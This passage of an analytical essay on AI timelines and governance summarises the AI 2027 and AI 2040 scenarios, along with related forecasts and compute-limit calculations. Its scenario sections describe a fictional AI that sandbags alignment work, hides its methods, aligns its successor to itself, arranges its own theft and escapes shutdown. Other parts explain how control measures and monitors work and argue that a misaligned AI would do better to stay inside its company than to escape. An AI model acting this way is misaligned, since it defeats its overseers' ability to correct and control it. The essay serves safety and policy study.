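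Gan also assumes that lessons from an AC carry over to much stronger models. If they don't, research would have to be more productive to keep both promises. The first two rows of the toy example differ on the same question, but at an earlier stage. A year spent studying an AC is well timed if a TED-AI fails in similar ways, but mostly wasted otherwise.

### Risk forecasts tied to a date

Very few forecasters have said how their estimate of the risk depends on when AI arrives. Lifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, noted that no earlier survey seemed to have asked, and gave these rough figures for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe:

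| AGI arrives | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| before 2025 | 65% |
| 2025–2030 | 60% |
| 2030–2040 | 55% |
| 2040–2060 | 50% |
| after 2060 | 45% |

Moving the date from the late 2020s to the 2040s or 2050s lowers the risk by only ten points. Lifland expected extra time to help most if alignment can be solved through hard technical work, and to make little difference if alignment is easy. If success depended on governments slowing AI development, Lifland thought a later date was slightly better, although the companies leading by then might care less about safety.

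The figures are old, and Lifland called them exploratory. At the time, Lifland gave AGI a 9% chance of arriving before 2030. The figures also describe different possible worlds, so they don't show what would happen if someone delayed AI in this one.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of an AI takeover for different levels of preparation instead of different dates, and the range is much wider. The risk is 7% under Plan A, in which strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work, and 75% under a Plan E with almost no dedicated effort. The plans also differ in political will and effort, so the 68-point gap isn't the effect of ten extra years alone. But it is more than three times the gap in risk between Lifland's earliest and latest dates, which is roughly what we would expect if time helps mainly when people have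 a plan for using it.

### Planning without knowing the date

People often argue that anyone choosing what to work on should concentrate on early arrival dates, because early arrival is more dangerous and fewer people are preparing for it. Forethought replies that the value of preventing a takeover also depends on how good the future would be afterwards. It guesses that this value is 30–50% higher for arrival in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a slower and better-prepared transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. It guesses that the value is lower for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because authoritarian countries would probably have more influence.

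A researcher who could lower the takeover risk by one point in a 2035 world should concentrate on 2027 only if they could lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in a 2027 world. Forethought thinks that experienced people who can start immediately may well meet that condition. It advises funders to focus on dates closer to 2035, because money takes longer to spend well. People working on problems other than takeover should, in its view, focus on even later dates. Forethought acknowledges that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have produced a different best date.

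Forethought's *Broad Timelines* considers how to plan when the date is very uncertain, and points out that many plans need to produce results before AI transforms the world. A reply accepts many of its points but argues that most people should still plan for early dates. Early dates are riskier, and they are also easier to plan for because less will have changed by then.

Suppose a funder can pay for either better monitoring of AI agents this year or a training programme that would do three times as much good but takes five years. If the programme would be worthless once a SAR has arrived, it is the better choice only when the chance that no SAR arrives within five years is above one third. Someone who accepted Lifland's forecast in August could reasonably have chosen the programme, but someone following the same forecasters after November would probably choose the monitoring.

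Choosing to plan for an early date doesn't mean a good plan exists. *What's the short timeline plan?* found several published lists of safety measures insufficient for the stakes, though it acknowledged that they weren't meant as complete plans.

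## The two endings of AI 2027

One way to check a plan is scenario analysis, which means writing out step by step what could happen if people followed it, with dates and decisions, and looking for steps that don't fit together. For example, someone writing a scenario for a plan to "pause if the AI looks dangerous" has to decide who has the authority to pause and what a rival two months behind does in the meantime, which the plan leaves out.

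A scenario doesn't give a probability by itself. Each added detail makes a story easier to check but less likely to come true as written. *AI 2027* had to specify exactly what a misaligned AI would want, and Lifland recalled on AXRP that the authors gave their choice a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. Picking the most likely event at every step would make the story too uneventful, because something with a 3% chance each month is unlikely in any given month but has a two-in-three chance of happening within three years. Lifland thinks the authors probably should have included more strange events.

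### How the authors wrote it

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The group worked forwards from the present, asking what would happen next until it reached an ending. It repeatedly scrapped the result and started again. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.

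The AI 2027 team wasn't aiming for any particular ending, and in the first one they reached, AI kills everyone. They then went back to the last big decision in the scenario and wrote a second branch in which people stay in control. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that the second branch was harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

The authors arrived at the bad ending by following their assumptions, but they wrote the good one to reach a chosen result. The good ending is therefore more useful as a list of what would have to go right than as a forecast.

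### From coding agents to Agent-4

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival DeepCent, which starts about six months behind. OpenBrain uses its models mainly to speed up its own research. The speed-ups below apply only to algorithms, so a 10x speed-up means the models improve about five times as fast.

| Date in the story | What happens | Speed of algorithmic progress |
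|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps OpenBrain's staff with coding | 1.5x |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best engineers but has the research taste of a below-average scientist | 3x |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 becomes a Superhuman Coder | 4x |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute usefully | 10x |
| August 2027 | The White House makes plans in case the US loses its lead | 25x |
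| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50x |

In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 each think about 50 times as fast as a person. They speed up AI research only 50-fold because experiments have to wait for chips. DeepCent is two months behind by then, having stolen Agent-2 in February.

OpenBrain also changes how its models reason. Agent-2 reasons in written English, which staff can read, but Agent-3 passes long lists of numbers from one step to the next. These lists carry far more information, but people can't read them. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that if the first AI to automate research still reasons in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and their story should be more optimistic.

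Agent-3 learns to be honest only where the training process can check its answers. It produces work that looks good rather than work that is good, though it isn't plotting against anyone. Agent-4 is trained mostly to succeed at difficult tasks, and it ends up with goals that conflict with OpenBrain's written rules for its models. It does most of its assigned work but deliberately does badly at the alignment research most likely to expose it. It also plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

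### What the staff find, and who decides

The first clue is that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to them. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that the undisturbed model was deliberately doing those tasks badly. Probes, which look for patterns inside the network, also show Agent-4 thinking about deception and takeover during unrelated work. Finally, the safety team deliberately trains some models to be misaligned and finds that its methods can't reliably detect or remove the misalignment.

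None of this proves that Agent-4 is misaligned, because the probes often give false alarms and the deliberately misaligned models show only that Agent-4 could be hiding something. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because a pause could let China take the lead.

In October, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. After a public outcry, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so the outcome depends on two people's votes.

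### If the committee votes to continue

OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but don't solve the problem. In November, Agent-4 finishes Agent-5, which is very good at keeping the committee reassured. China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders tell the President there is no reason to stop while they are winning. By the end of December, the AI is superintelligent, and people have lost their last realistic chance of controlling it.

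For two years, life mostly gets better. Governments pay generous benefits to people who lose their jobs, new medicines arrive every week, and the people who warned of disaster look foolish. By the end of 2028, AI-run factories are making a million robots a month. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, negotiate what looks like a peace treaty and hand control to a joint successor called Consensus-1. In mid-2030, it releases biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors.

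Lifland explained on AXRP that the AI waits to make sure it can run its factories without people, and that it loses very little by waiting.

### If the committee votes to slow down

OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. The copies then have to message each other in English, and weaker models search the messages for lies. The company, which had about ten alignment researchers, also brings in several dozen from outside.

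The researchers then take saved copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each one the same questions about its past work. The copies contradict each other. The researchers work out that Agent-4 had learned to read the inner workings of neural networks and had hidden the method in order to use it to control Agent-5. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English. It is still misaligned, but staff can read its reasoning, so it can't plot much without somebody noticing. Safer-1 speeds up research 20x, compared with the 70x Agent-4 had reached by then, so it needs three and a half months to make the progress Agent-4 would make in one.

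To make up for this, the President uses emergency powers to close the AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The committee must now approve any change to the models' rules, and all its members can read each other's conversations with the AI, so no member can secretly use it against the rest.

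Hundreds of researchers then try training methods on Safer-1 and read its reasoning to see which goals it has learned. One method works, and by January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned and whose reasoning people can read. Safer-3 is more capable, but people can no longer read its reasoning, so Safer-2 checks it for them. Safer-3 designs Safer-4, a superintelligence, which arrives in April.

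The slowdown ending then shares many events with the race ending, including the robot factories and a treaty that creates Consensus-1. The main difference is that the American AI is now aligned with human interests.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | designs its successor | shut down |
| OpenBrain's share of AI computing power | about 20% | 50% |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
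| Treaty between the AIs | 2029, both misaligned | July 2028, only the Chinese one misaligned |
| By the end of 2030 | everyone is dead | people are settling the solar system |

The second ending is only partly happy. A few officials and executives control the most powerful technology in history, and the authors consider it plausible that this group would keep that power permanently.

### What the comparison isolates

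Every event before the vote is the same in both endings, so the better outcome can't come from a later date for automated research or from better preparation. Superintelligence arrives only four months later in the slowdown ending. The better outcome depends on how OpenBrain uses those months, which fits Bostrom's argument that a short pause is most valuable once researchers have the dangerous system.

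Comparing the two endings doesn't isolate the effect of the vote, though, because the slowdown ending also adds a takeover of rival companies' chips and a successful alignment method. A real committee could vote to slow down without getting either.

The vote also comes after AI has taken over the research, when people have few good choices left. OpenBrain has to use Agent-4 to help train Safer-1 because its staff can't keep up without it. The company might have been in a much better position if it had hired more alignment researchers in 2025 or kept its models' reasoning readable, but neither ending covers that case.

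### How much luck the good ending needs

People first have to notice the misalignment. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider it very plausible that nobody would, because Agent-4 is already better than any human at AI research and the company might put little effort into looking.

OpenBrain also needs its two-month lead. The slowdown has used it up by December, when the two countries' models are about equally capable. OpenBrain pulls ahead again because it has five times as many chips as DeepCent and because American cyberattacks slow the Chinese project by up to 40%. Without OpenBrain's extra chips, slowing down would probably have put a misaligned Chinese AI in the lead.

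The alignment work also has to succeed within about three months. Lifland said on AXRP that the group tried for a while to write an ending that would still go well if alignment took longer, but they couldn't make the international politics realistic. That failure may be the exercise's most useful result, because a general recommendation to slow down would not have revealed the problem. Even in the published ending, staff can't be sure that Safer-4 is aligned, since AI wrote most of the tests and safety arguments.

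Suppose there is a 60% chance that staff notice the misalignment, and a 60% chance of each later step if the ones before it succeed: the committee slows down, alignment works in time, and nobody seizes power. The chance of all four is then about 13%. The 60% figures are invented, and the result isn't the overall chance of a good future, because Agent-4 might never have become misaligned. But it shows why AI Futures Project wouldn't want anyone to rely on this route. The group describes it as a best guess at how people could "muddle through" and says that it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment.

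### Is the takeover plausible?

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where one of the scenario's authors used to work, praises the scenario but calls the race ending the only realistic path. It objects to the "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. The scenario's authors would agree with much of this criticism.

Kokotajlo and Lifland gathered from private conversations that many people at AI companies expect something like the race ending but with aligned AI, and so see no need to slow down. Kokotajlo and Lifland are themselves unsure about Agent-4's goals, and think it might well care about people to some extent.

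AXRP host Daniel Filan asked why Agent-4 succeeds in aligning its successor on the first attempt when people find alignment so hard. Lifland replied that Agent-4 puts in perhaps a thousand times as much thought as human researchers could. Passing on goals it already has may also be easier than giving an AI someone else's. This answer is reasonable, and it implies that enough good research can solve alignment. That is encouraging if people can get trustworthy AI to do the research.

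Lifland thinks a misaligned AI would do better to stay inside its company than to escape. This answers another common objection, that such an AI would try to escape and somebody would catch it. The leading companies own most of the chips, so an escaped copy would soon fall behind the models still inside. An AI that seems loyal can also count on companies and governments to hand it more and more decisions.

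The killing at the end is less certain than the loss of control. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. Filan raised an argument from an earlier guest, Guive Assadi, that AIs with different goals would respect property rights, including people's, because each would expect better AIs to come later and would want the same protection from them. Lifland doubts that this would work in a fast takeoff, where a few companies or governments might settle the future before such an arrangement could form. Assadi's argument is stronger in a slow takeoff.

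### Stories written in reply

Kokotajlo and colleagues offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones resulted. One of the most detailed is *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), which Steven Veld wrote while working with the AI Futures Project. In this scenario, Agent-4 fights back, and OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind, which Lifland now considers more realistic than a single dominant company.

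In Veld's story, Agent-4 expects the staff to catch it, so it uses its control of OpenBrain's cybersecurity to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. It then forms an alliance with DeepCent's model. The President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, but copies escape to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud services around the world. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* therefore also relies on the luck of Agent-4 letting people turn it off.

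Competition also helps in one way, because the President can give the chips to another company, Elaris Labs, after losing confidence in Agent-4. Elaris has held off on unreadable reasoning until it can use it safely, and its model looks more trustworthy than OpenBrain's. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain has to go back to an older model and build a new one.

Veld keeps the original dates to avoid changing too many things at once, but expects that much of the story would go the same way in 2030 or 2035, because it depends more on the speed of takeoff than on when takeoff begins. This is an assumption, since no version of the story is set later. It also treats the start date and speed of takeoff as independent, although a later start may well go with a slower takeoff. The committee would have more choices if it had two years to examine Agent-4 instead of two months.

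*AI 2040*, a later story by the AI Futures Project that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, is about a delay that the United States and China agree on, so it doesn't show how a delay with technical causes would turn out.

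## AI 2040 and the case for acting early

In *AI 2027*, people get a chance to slow down only after AI has taken over the research. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, the decision comes at an earlier stage. The United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. AI Futures Project says it would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement.

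The six authors, who include Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt, call their proposal Plan A and describe it as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They don't expect governments to carry it out, but they try to predict what would happen if governments did. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains that America makes only good choices in it, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when that benefits it. The scenario can therefore test whether China would have reasons to stay in a deal, but not whether an American president would propose one.

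### The measures in order

| When | What happens | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China agree to slow down | A race in which neither side dares to be careful |
| 2029–30 | They trace the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect | Secret training runs |
| From 2030 | Companies publish their AI research | Hidden dangers, and one company pulling far ahead |
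| From 2030 | Both governments raise a shared limit on capabilities step by step | An intelligence explosion |
| Mid-2030s | Companies pause at Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Superintelligence before anyone can align it |
| Until about 2040 | AI experts in guarded data centres work on alignment | Handing power to AIs that only seem loyal |
| 2040 | Aligned AIs get a veto over acts such as a nuclear launch, and superintelligence follows | War, coups and the collapse of the deal |

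Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. New chips are fairly easy to control because so few factories make them. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Under Plan A, the factories may sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors check that they comply. Most existing chips are in data centres that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and governments can trace most of the rest through sales records. Alexander reports that the group estimates governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

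Inspectors also need equipment that shows what the chips are doing. Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations developing it, thinks it could be ready in one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, finds that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, and that they could verify some simpler agreements using existing hardware. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo put the initial cost at under $10 billion, with a further 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre.

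Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba still train the models, but only up to a limit that rises at the same time in both countries. They have to publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, though customers' conversations stay private. Kokotajlo expects this to improve safety research and let outsiders check which values a company is giving its AI. The publishing also lets other companies catch up, so dozens eventually reach the frontier.

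Safety during the pause in the mid-2030s rests mainly on *control*, which means preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it wants to, so the pause doesn't depend on the AIs being aligned. Guards search visitors for USB drives, AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour, and people read the models' reasoning. Data connections are so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. A 10-terabyte model, for example, would take 25 years to copy over a link carrying 100 kilobits a second. A data centre that served millions of customers would need a much faster link, so it would have to rely more on the other defences.

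Researchers first try to make these AIs trustworthy enough to do honest alignment research, then have billions of copies do it. If that fails, the pause can continue. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in ten years on their own, but thinks a billion trustworthy AIs working at 100 times human speed might do it in a few. He thinks three months is far too short, partly because a misaligned AI may hide its failures, and partly because researchers will probably have to stop and start again several times on the way to superintelligence.

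Life during the slowdown still changes very fast. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and governments then limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid work, and a "citizens' dividend" supports the rest. Plan A avoids some of the harm from waiting that Bostrom describes, because expert-level AIs would already be looking for cures in the 2030s. The growth figures are among the most disputed parts of the scenario, but the case for slowing down doesn't depend on them.

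### How less computing power stretches a takeoff

AI research would still need chips for experiments even if AI did all the thinking. In *Plan A*, a list of open questions from the day after the launch, Larsen (2026) gives the group's estimate that a tenfold cut in computing power for research would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving today.

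If the same relationship holds for larger and smaller cuts, then

length of takeoff = length at full speed × c^k

where c is the size of the cut and k is log₁₀ 6, or about 0.78. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 18 months from the Automated Coder (AC) to TED-AI, which Gan also used, then becomes:

| Cut in research computing power | Length of takeoff | Using Larsen's 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
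| none | 18 months | |
| 2 times less | 31 months | 26–34 months |
| 10 times less | 9 years | 5–12 years |
| 30 times less | 21 years | 10–32 years |

Gan assumed that quadrupling a company's chips would double its speed, which makes k equal to 0.5. A tenfold cut would then stretch the 18 months to a little under five years, slightly below the bottom of Larsen's interval. Even on that assumption, the takeoff would no longer fit inside one presidential term.

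The rule also has to limit the amount of computing power, not just the share that goes to research. If companies could use only a tenth of their computing power for research but their total doubled every six months, that tenth would equal their original total after 20 months.

### If the agreement fails

Alexander compares the deal to arms control treaties. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted decades, but the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. One of the scenario's authors, replying to a reader of Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, estimated about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or become much weaker before 2040.

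A failed deal could be worse than no deal because chip factories would keep running during it. Kokotajlo expects that companies could then resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls this stockpile "dry tinder". Applied in reverse, the formula implies that ten times as much computing power would shorten an 18-month takeoff to three months, and a hundred times as much would shorten it to two weeks.

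AI 2040 proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If the deal breaks down, the data centres built since it began are destroyed, and any new race starts with roughly the chips of 2029. This removes most of the advantage of leaving the deal to race.

The threat to destroy the newer data centres would be more credible in 2031 than in 2036. By 2036, AI does most of the work and pays for most people's income, so carrying out the threat would wreck the economy. A government might well tolerate a little cheating to avoid that. Larsen is interested in a version of the plan that puts tighter limits on the number of chips and looser limits on algorithms, which would leave a smaller stockpile and be easier to enforce.

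Kokotajlo also gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A. This is hard to reconcile with a 50% chance that the deal fails. Together, the two estimates imply that at most 30% of failed deals would end in catastrophe, yet Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on people. He may expect a few years of public research to make the world much safer than it is today, or his 15% may assume the deal mostly holds.

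### The plans it competes with

*AI 2040* compares Plan A with four alternatives, Plans B, C, D and S. In Plan D, companies keep racing at full speed. In Plan S, governments stop frontier development for at least several years, and perhaps indefinitely. The letters only partly match those in Greenblatt's 2025 list.

AI 2040 presents Plan A as the best plan its team has found, but Larsen describes several others as potentially competitive with it. One is Plan S, and in another the United States regulates its own companies first and seeks an agreement later. Governments could also limit their stocks of AI chips, much as they have limited missiles, or build frontier AI in a single international project and keep everyone else well behind it. Nobody has worked out these alternatives in as much detail, so some of Plan A's apparent weaknesses may be visible only because it is described more fully.

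Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have proposed an agreement much closer to Plan S. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both large training runs and dangerous AI research, while people could keep using today's safe applications. Plan A depends on similar inspections but treats new algorithms in nearly the opposite way, by requiring companies to publish their research.

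The AI Futures Project's main objection to Plan S is that a long halt would probably collapse before anyone had solved alignment. If a deal has a 50% chance of failing between late 2029 and 2040, its yearly risk of failure is about 6%, assuming that risk is constant. At that rate, a 25-year halt would have only about a one-in-five chance of surviving. Plan S might be more stable than that estimate suggests, because a total ban on frontier training is easier to check than a limit that both sides keep renegotiating. Plan S also wouldn't create an economy that depends on the data centres governments may have to destroy.

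However, a secret project would matter more under Plan S. If everyone else stopped AI development at its 2029 level, a hidden team that made slow progress for ten years could end up far ahead. Under Plan A, the team would still be competing with billions of legally operated AIs at expert level.

### What an early start gains for each measure

Some of Plan A's measures lose value faster than others if they start late. Chip tracking gains a great deal from an early start because the world's stock of chips is growing quickly. Kwa's model assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year. If governments registered every new chip from January 2027, the older, unregistered chips would make up only about 6% of the total by January 2030. A country that could have hidden 1.5% of all computing power without the register could then hide less than 0.1%, assuming it couldn't also hide registered chips.

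If tracking starts once coding is automated, AI can help write the inspection software, but factories still have to make the equipment and both countries' engineers have to check it for tampering. One to two years of preparation would take up most or all of an 18-month takeoff. Once research is automated, governments would probably have to rely on existing hardware and cruder methods, such as switching off whole data centres. That could stop training, but it would also cut off customers, so it would be harder to sustain.

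A limit on research computing power works differently, because it multiplies whatever time is left. Under a tenfold cut, every month of full-speed takeoff that passes before the limit starts costs six months of slower progress:

| When the limit starts | Total time from AC to TED-AI |
|---|---|
| When the AC arrives | 9 years |
| 6 months later | 6½ years |
| 12 months later | 4 years |
| 17 months later | just under 2 years |

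The second and third rows probably include a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), so a government that acted after research was automated could still gain years if it could impose the limit within weeks and enforce it. Doing both would be difficult for a government that had never measured how companies use their chips.

Starting the limit before the AC would also delay automated coding. Safety researchers would have longer to prepare, but would spend more of that time on models unlike the dangerous ones. The domestic version Kokotajlo proposes is much milder than a tenfold cut. Companies would have to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. If they now use about half for research, as Gan assumes, that is a 2.5-fold cut, and a takeoff would take about twice as long. The bigger benefit might be that regulators would learn to check such a rule before a lot depended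 on it.

Protecting model weights suffers most from a late start, because nobody can take back a stolen copy. Theft also becomes more serious as models improve, since today's weights would give a thief a good coding assistant that will be out of date within a year, while a stolen SAR could do the work of a research staff. IFP recommends that US agencies agree on security guidelines for model weights and test them in a government facility. If this work began only after research was automated, the weights could be stolen before the facility opened. In *AI 2040*, companies resume building stronger models in January 2030 because they have quickly become confident that they can prevent theft. Larsen admits that the plan partly depends on experts eventually agreeing whether theft is possible.

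Alignment research is the main exception. Much of it needs models close to the dangerous ones, so Plan A schedules most of it after the pause in the mid-2030s. But the work of keeping models' reasoning readable and training people to examine it has to start early.

The scenario's dates now look late. In July 2026, Kokotajlo thought there was a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, before the scenario's 2029 deal. By November, he and his colleagues expected a SAR in 2027. If they are right, work on inspection equipment that began today would at best finish around the time a SAR arrived, and a deal signed in 2029 would come one to two years after it. AI 2040 uses 2029 to give the story a concrete timeline, and favors earlier action by governments. But under the November forecast, a treaty before automated research is much less likely, and measures that one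 government can introduce alone are more valuable.

### Would governments agree to it?

In July, the authors put the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%. Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo soon revised his estimate. More than three months after the launch, Ryuta Hamamoto gave the authors' odds as 3–15% for Plan A and 25–50% for Plan D. In both sets of figures, they think a full race is more likely than their own proposal.

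China's interests are one of the main uncertainties. Alexander argues that China is currently losing, so an enforced tie would suit it. Mowshowitz reports the opposite view of two commentators, who think China would never sign a deal that left it permanently behind, and the United States wouldn't sign one that gave up its lead. Since Plan A lets Chinese companies catch up, the United States may be harder to persuade than China. An American president would have to give up an advantage that many officials see as the reason for building AI quickly.

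The two governments already have an official AI dialogue, according to a September 2026 column in *Jewish World Review*. It followed about a dozen informal discussions among Chinese and Western groups since 2023. IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification. The column also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist had called for voluntary slowdowns, and that Anthropic thought slowing down would probably be good but extraordinarily hard to enforce.

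Kokotajlo now prefers that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. The first step would be much easier this way because it needs only one government. But the one-year limit in Gan's model would still apply if the leader stopped completely and its rival didn't.

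Mowshowitz answers claims that all this is politically impossible by pointing to the Covid pandemic. In January 2020, few people would have predicted lockdowns lasting months or trillions of dollars in cash payments. The comparison is a good reason to have a plan ready before a crisis, but it doesn't show that governments would choose this one. Lockdowns also didn't need a rival's consent, because governments imposed them within their own borders.

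### Secret projects and better algorithms

The 1.5% of chips that governments fail to find could support a secret project. The author who replied to Mowshowitz's reader thought such a project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the deal, even if a country had prepared well for cheating. They also estimated a 10% chance that it would reach TED-AI undetected before 2040.

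The table of takeoff lengths helps explain why the estimate is so low. If the project started in 2030 with an AC, it would need about 21 years to reach TED-AI. But the answer depends heavily on how much chips matter, and with Gan's assumption the project would need only about eight years and could finish in 2038. Neither calculation accounts for public research, which would give a secret team every legal laboratory's latest methods. Larsen says that members of the group had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario and that substantial uncertainty remains.

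Better algorithms are a problem for the deal even if nobody cheats, because they reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs. Alexander worries that AIs which now need enormous data centres might eventually run on an ordinary university's computers, and inspectors could never find all of those. So he thinks the deal should achieve its purpose within a few decades.

Buteau explains in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* that publication is meant to give companies less reason to race, because a company gains less from a breakthrough it can't keep secret. That may slow companies down, but many researchers look for better algorithms without expecting to keep them secret. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, though no law required it. Scher and colleagues' restrictions on research would address this more directly,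 but they would require policing what scientists may study and share.

Mowshowitz's reader argued that the pause at TED-AI couldn't last, because such rapid progress would produce superintelligence within a few years. The scenario's author asked who would build it, since regulators would watch all legal AI research. The reader answered that people would lose control of millions of AIs as able as top human experts, however closely they watched them. They disagree more about whether control works on expert-level AIs than about the treaty. A limit somewhat below TED-AI would be safer if the reader is right, but the weaker AIs would also give researchers less help with alignment.

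### Who would hold the power

The good ending of *AI 2027* leaves a handful of officials and executives in charge. Plan A, partly in response, would have dozens of companies at the frontier and make their training methods public. No chief executive would then be the only one with a large number of expert AIs, and people could check whether a model secretly favoured its owner.

The deal still needs powerful regulators to decide when the capability limit rises, which data centres get licences and who receives the income from the boom. Larsen says this part of the plan is especially uncertain and asks for proposals for a regulator that companies couldn't capture. A reader of the launch post pointed to a simpler way the plan could go wrong. If politicians came to believe AI was this dangerous, they might take over the companies, as American law may allow, instead of building a complicated system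 to keep them private and transparent. That would create the kind of concentrated control the plan is meant to avoid.

The plan ends around 2040, when people hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government to aligned AIs. Elected and unelected leaders would still make ordinary policy, but an AI could refuse to launch nuclear weapons for someone attempting a coup. This arrangement would be valuable with aligned AIs but disastrous otherwise. Alexander says the handover should happen only when people are very certain, but fear that the deal might collapse would also press them to decide sooner.

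### How many things have to go right

Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan as it was being written, calls the scenario "selective optimism". He objects that readers can't easily tell which events AI 2040 recommends and which it includes for realism. Mowshowitz accepts the description but argues that any route to a good outcome will involve unlikely events, and that Plan A has some room to recover if one of them doesn't happen. For example, the pause can run longer if alignment proves harder than expected.

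The individual measures also have some value without the rest. Chip tracking would help a government enforce export controls even if China refused to talk. Better security would protect model weights during a race, and whistleblower protections would help any agency trying to find out what companies were doing. Public research would work much less well if only partially adopted. If American companies published everything while Chinese companies published nothing, the American companies would give away their lead without getting any slowdown in return.

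### A check from other scenarios

One team wrote both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, so both reflect its assumptions about what drives events. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started from a different method. The think tank listed 25 factors that could shape AI and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI research is automated and whether the US is less than a year ahead of China. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, it discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

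The finished scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and how many organisations control its development. *AI 2027* and the world that Plan A is meant to prevent both belong at the fast, concentrated end. A government that prepared only for that end would neglect most of the scenarios.

In The Plateau, one of the slower scenarios, a shortage of good data limits progress, and models in 2026 still fail at basic reasoning. The team stopped adding material in April 2025, and AI's mathematical results in 2026 show stronger reasoning than the scenario describes. A plateau could still come later, perhaps when AI has to learn research judgment. Plan A would then do fairly little harm, because its capability limit would block models that nobody could build anyway. Companies would still have paid for inspection equipment and given up their trade secrets.

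The Centre for Future Generations discarded scenarios that combined an all-out AI arms race between the US and China without automated AI research. It considered them unrealistic because governments probably wouldn't treat AI as a top security priority before AI research was automated. If so, an agreement would be easier to reach before automation, while the rivalry was milder, but governments would also have less reason to want one. *AI 2040* deals with this by having a foresighted president act on a series of alarming incidents in the late 2020s.

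The European team also counts a binding treaty only if at least 20 countries or regions join, including the US, China and the EU. Plan A starts with two countries, so its deal wouldn't count in the first years. Two countries can agree faster than 20, but others might refuse limits they had no part in setting.

This check isn't fully independent. The European team drew on an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo and exchanged informal feedback with the people behind *AI 2027*. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes another five scenarios, built around uncertainties such as how fast AI improves and who has access to it. It leaves out new British policy so that officials can test their own ideas against each scenario. Nobody has published a similar test of Plan A in a world where AI improves slowly for ten years and then suddenly speeds up. By then, the inspectors might have lost their funding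 and the first signatories might have left office.

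## Commitments and proposals tied to research automation

No government has adopted anything like Plan A, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all treat automated AI research as a danger sign in their written policies. These policies are voluntary and contain no dates. They take effect when a company judges that its models, or its pace of progress, have passed a certain threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had passed its threshold.

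### Anthropic's threshold

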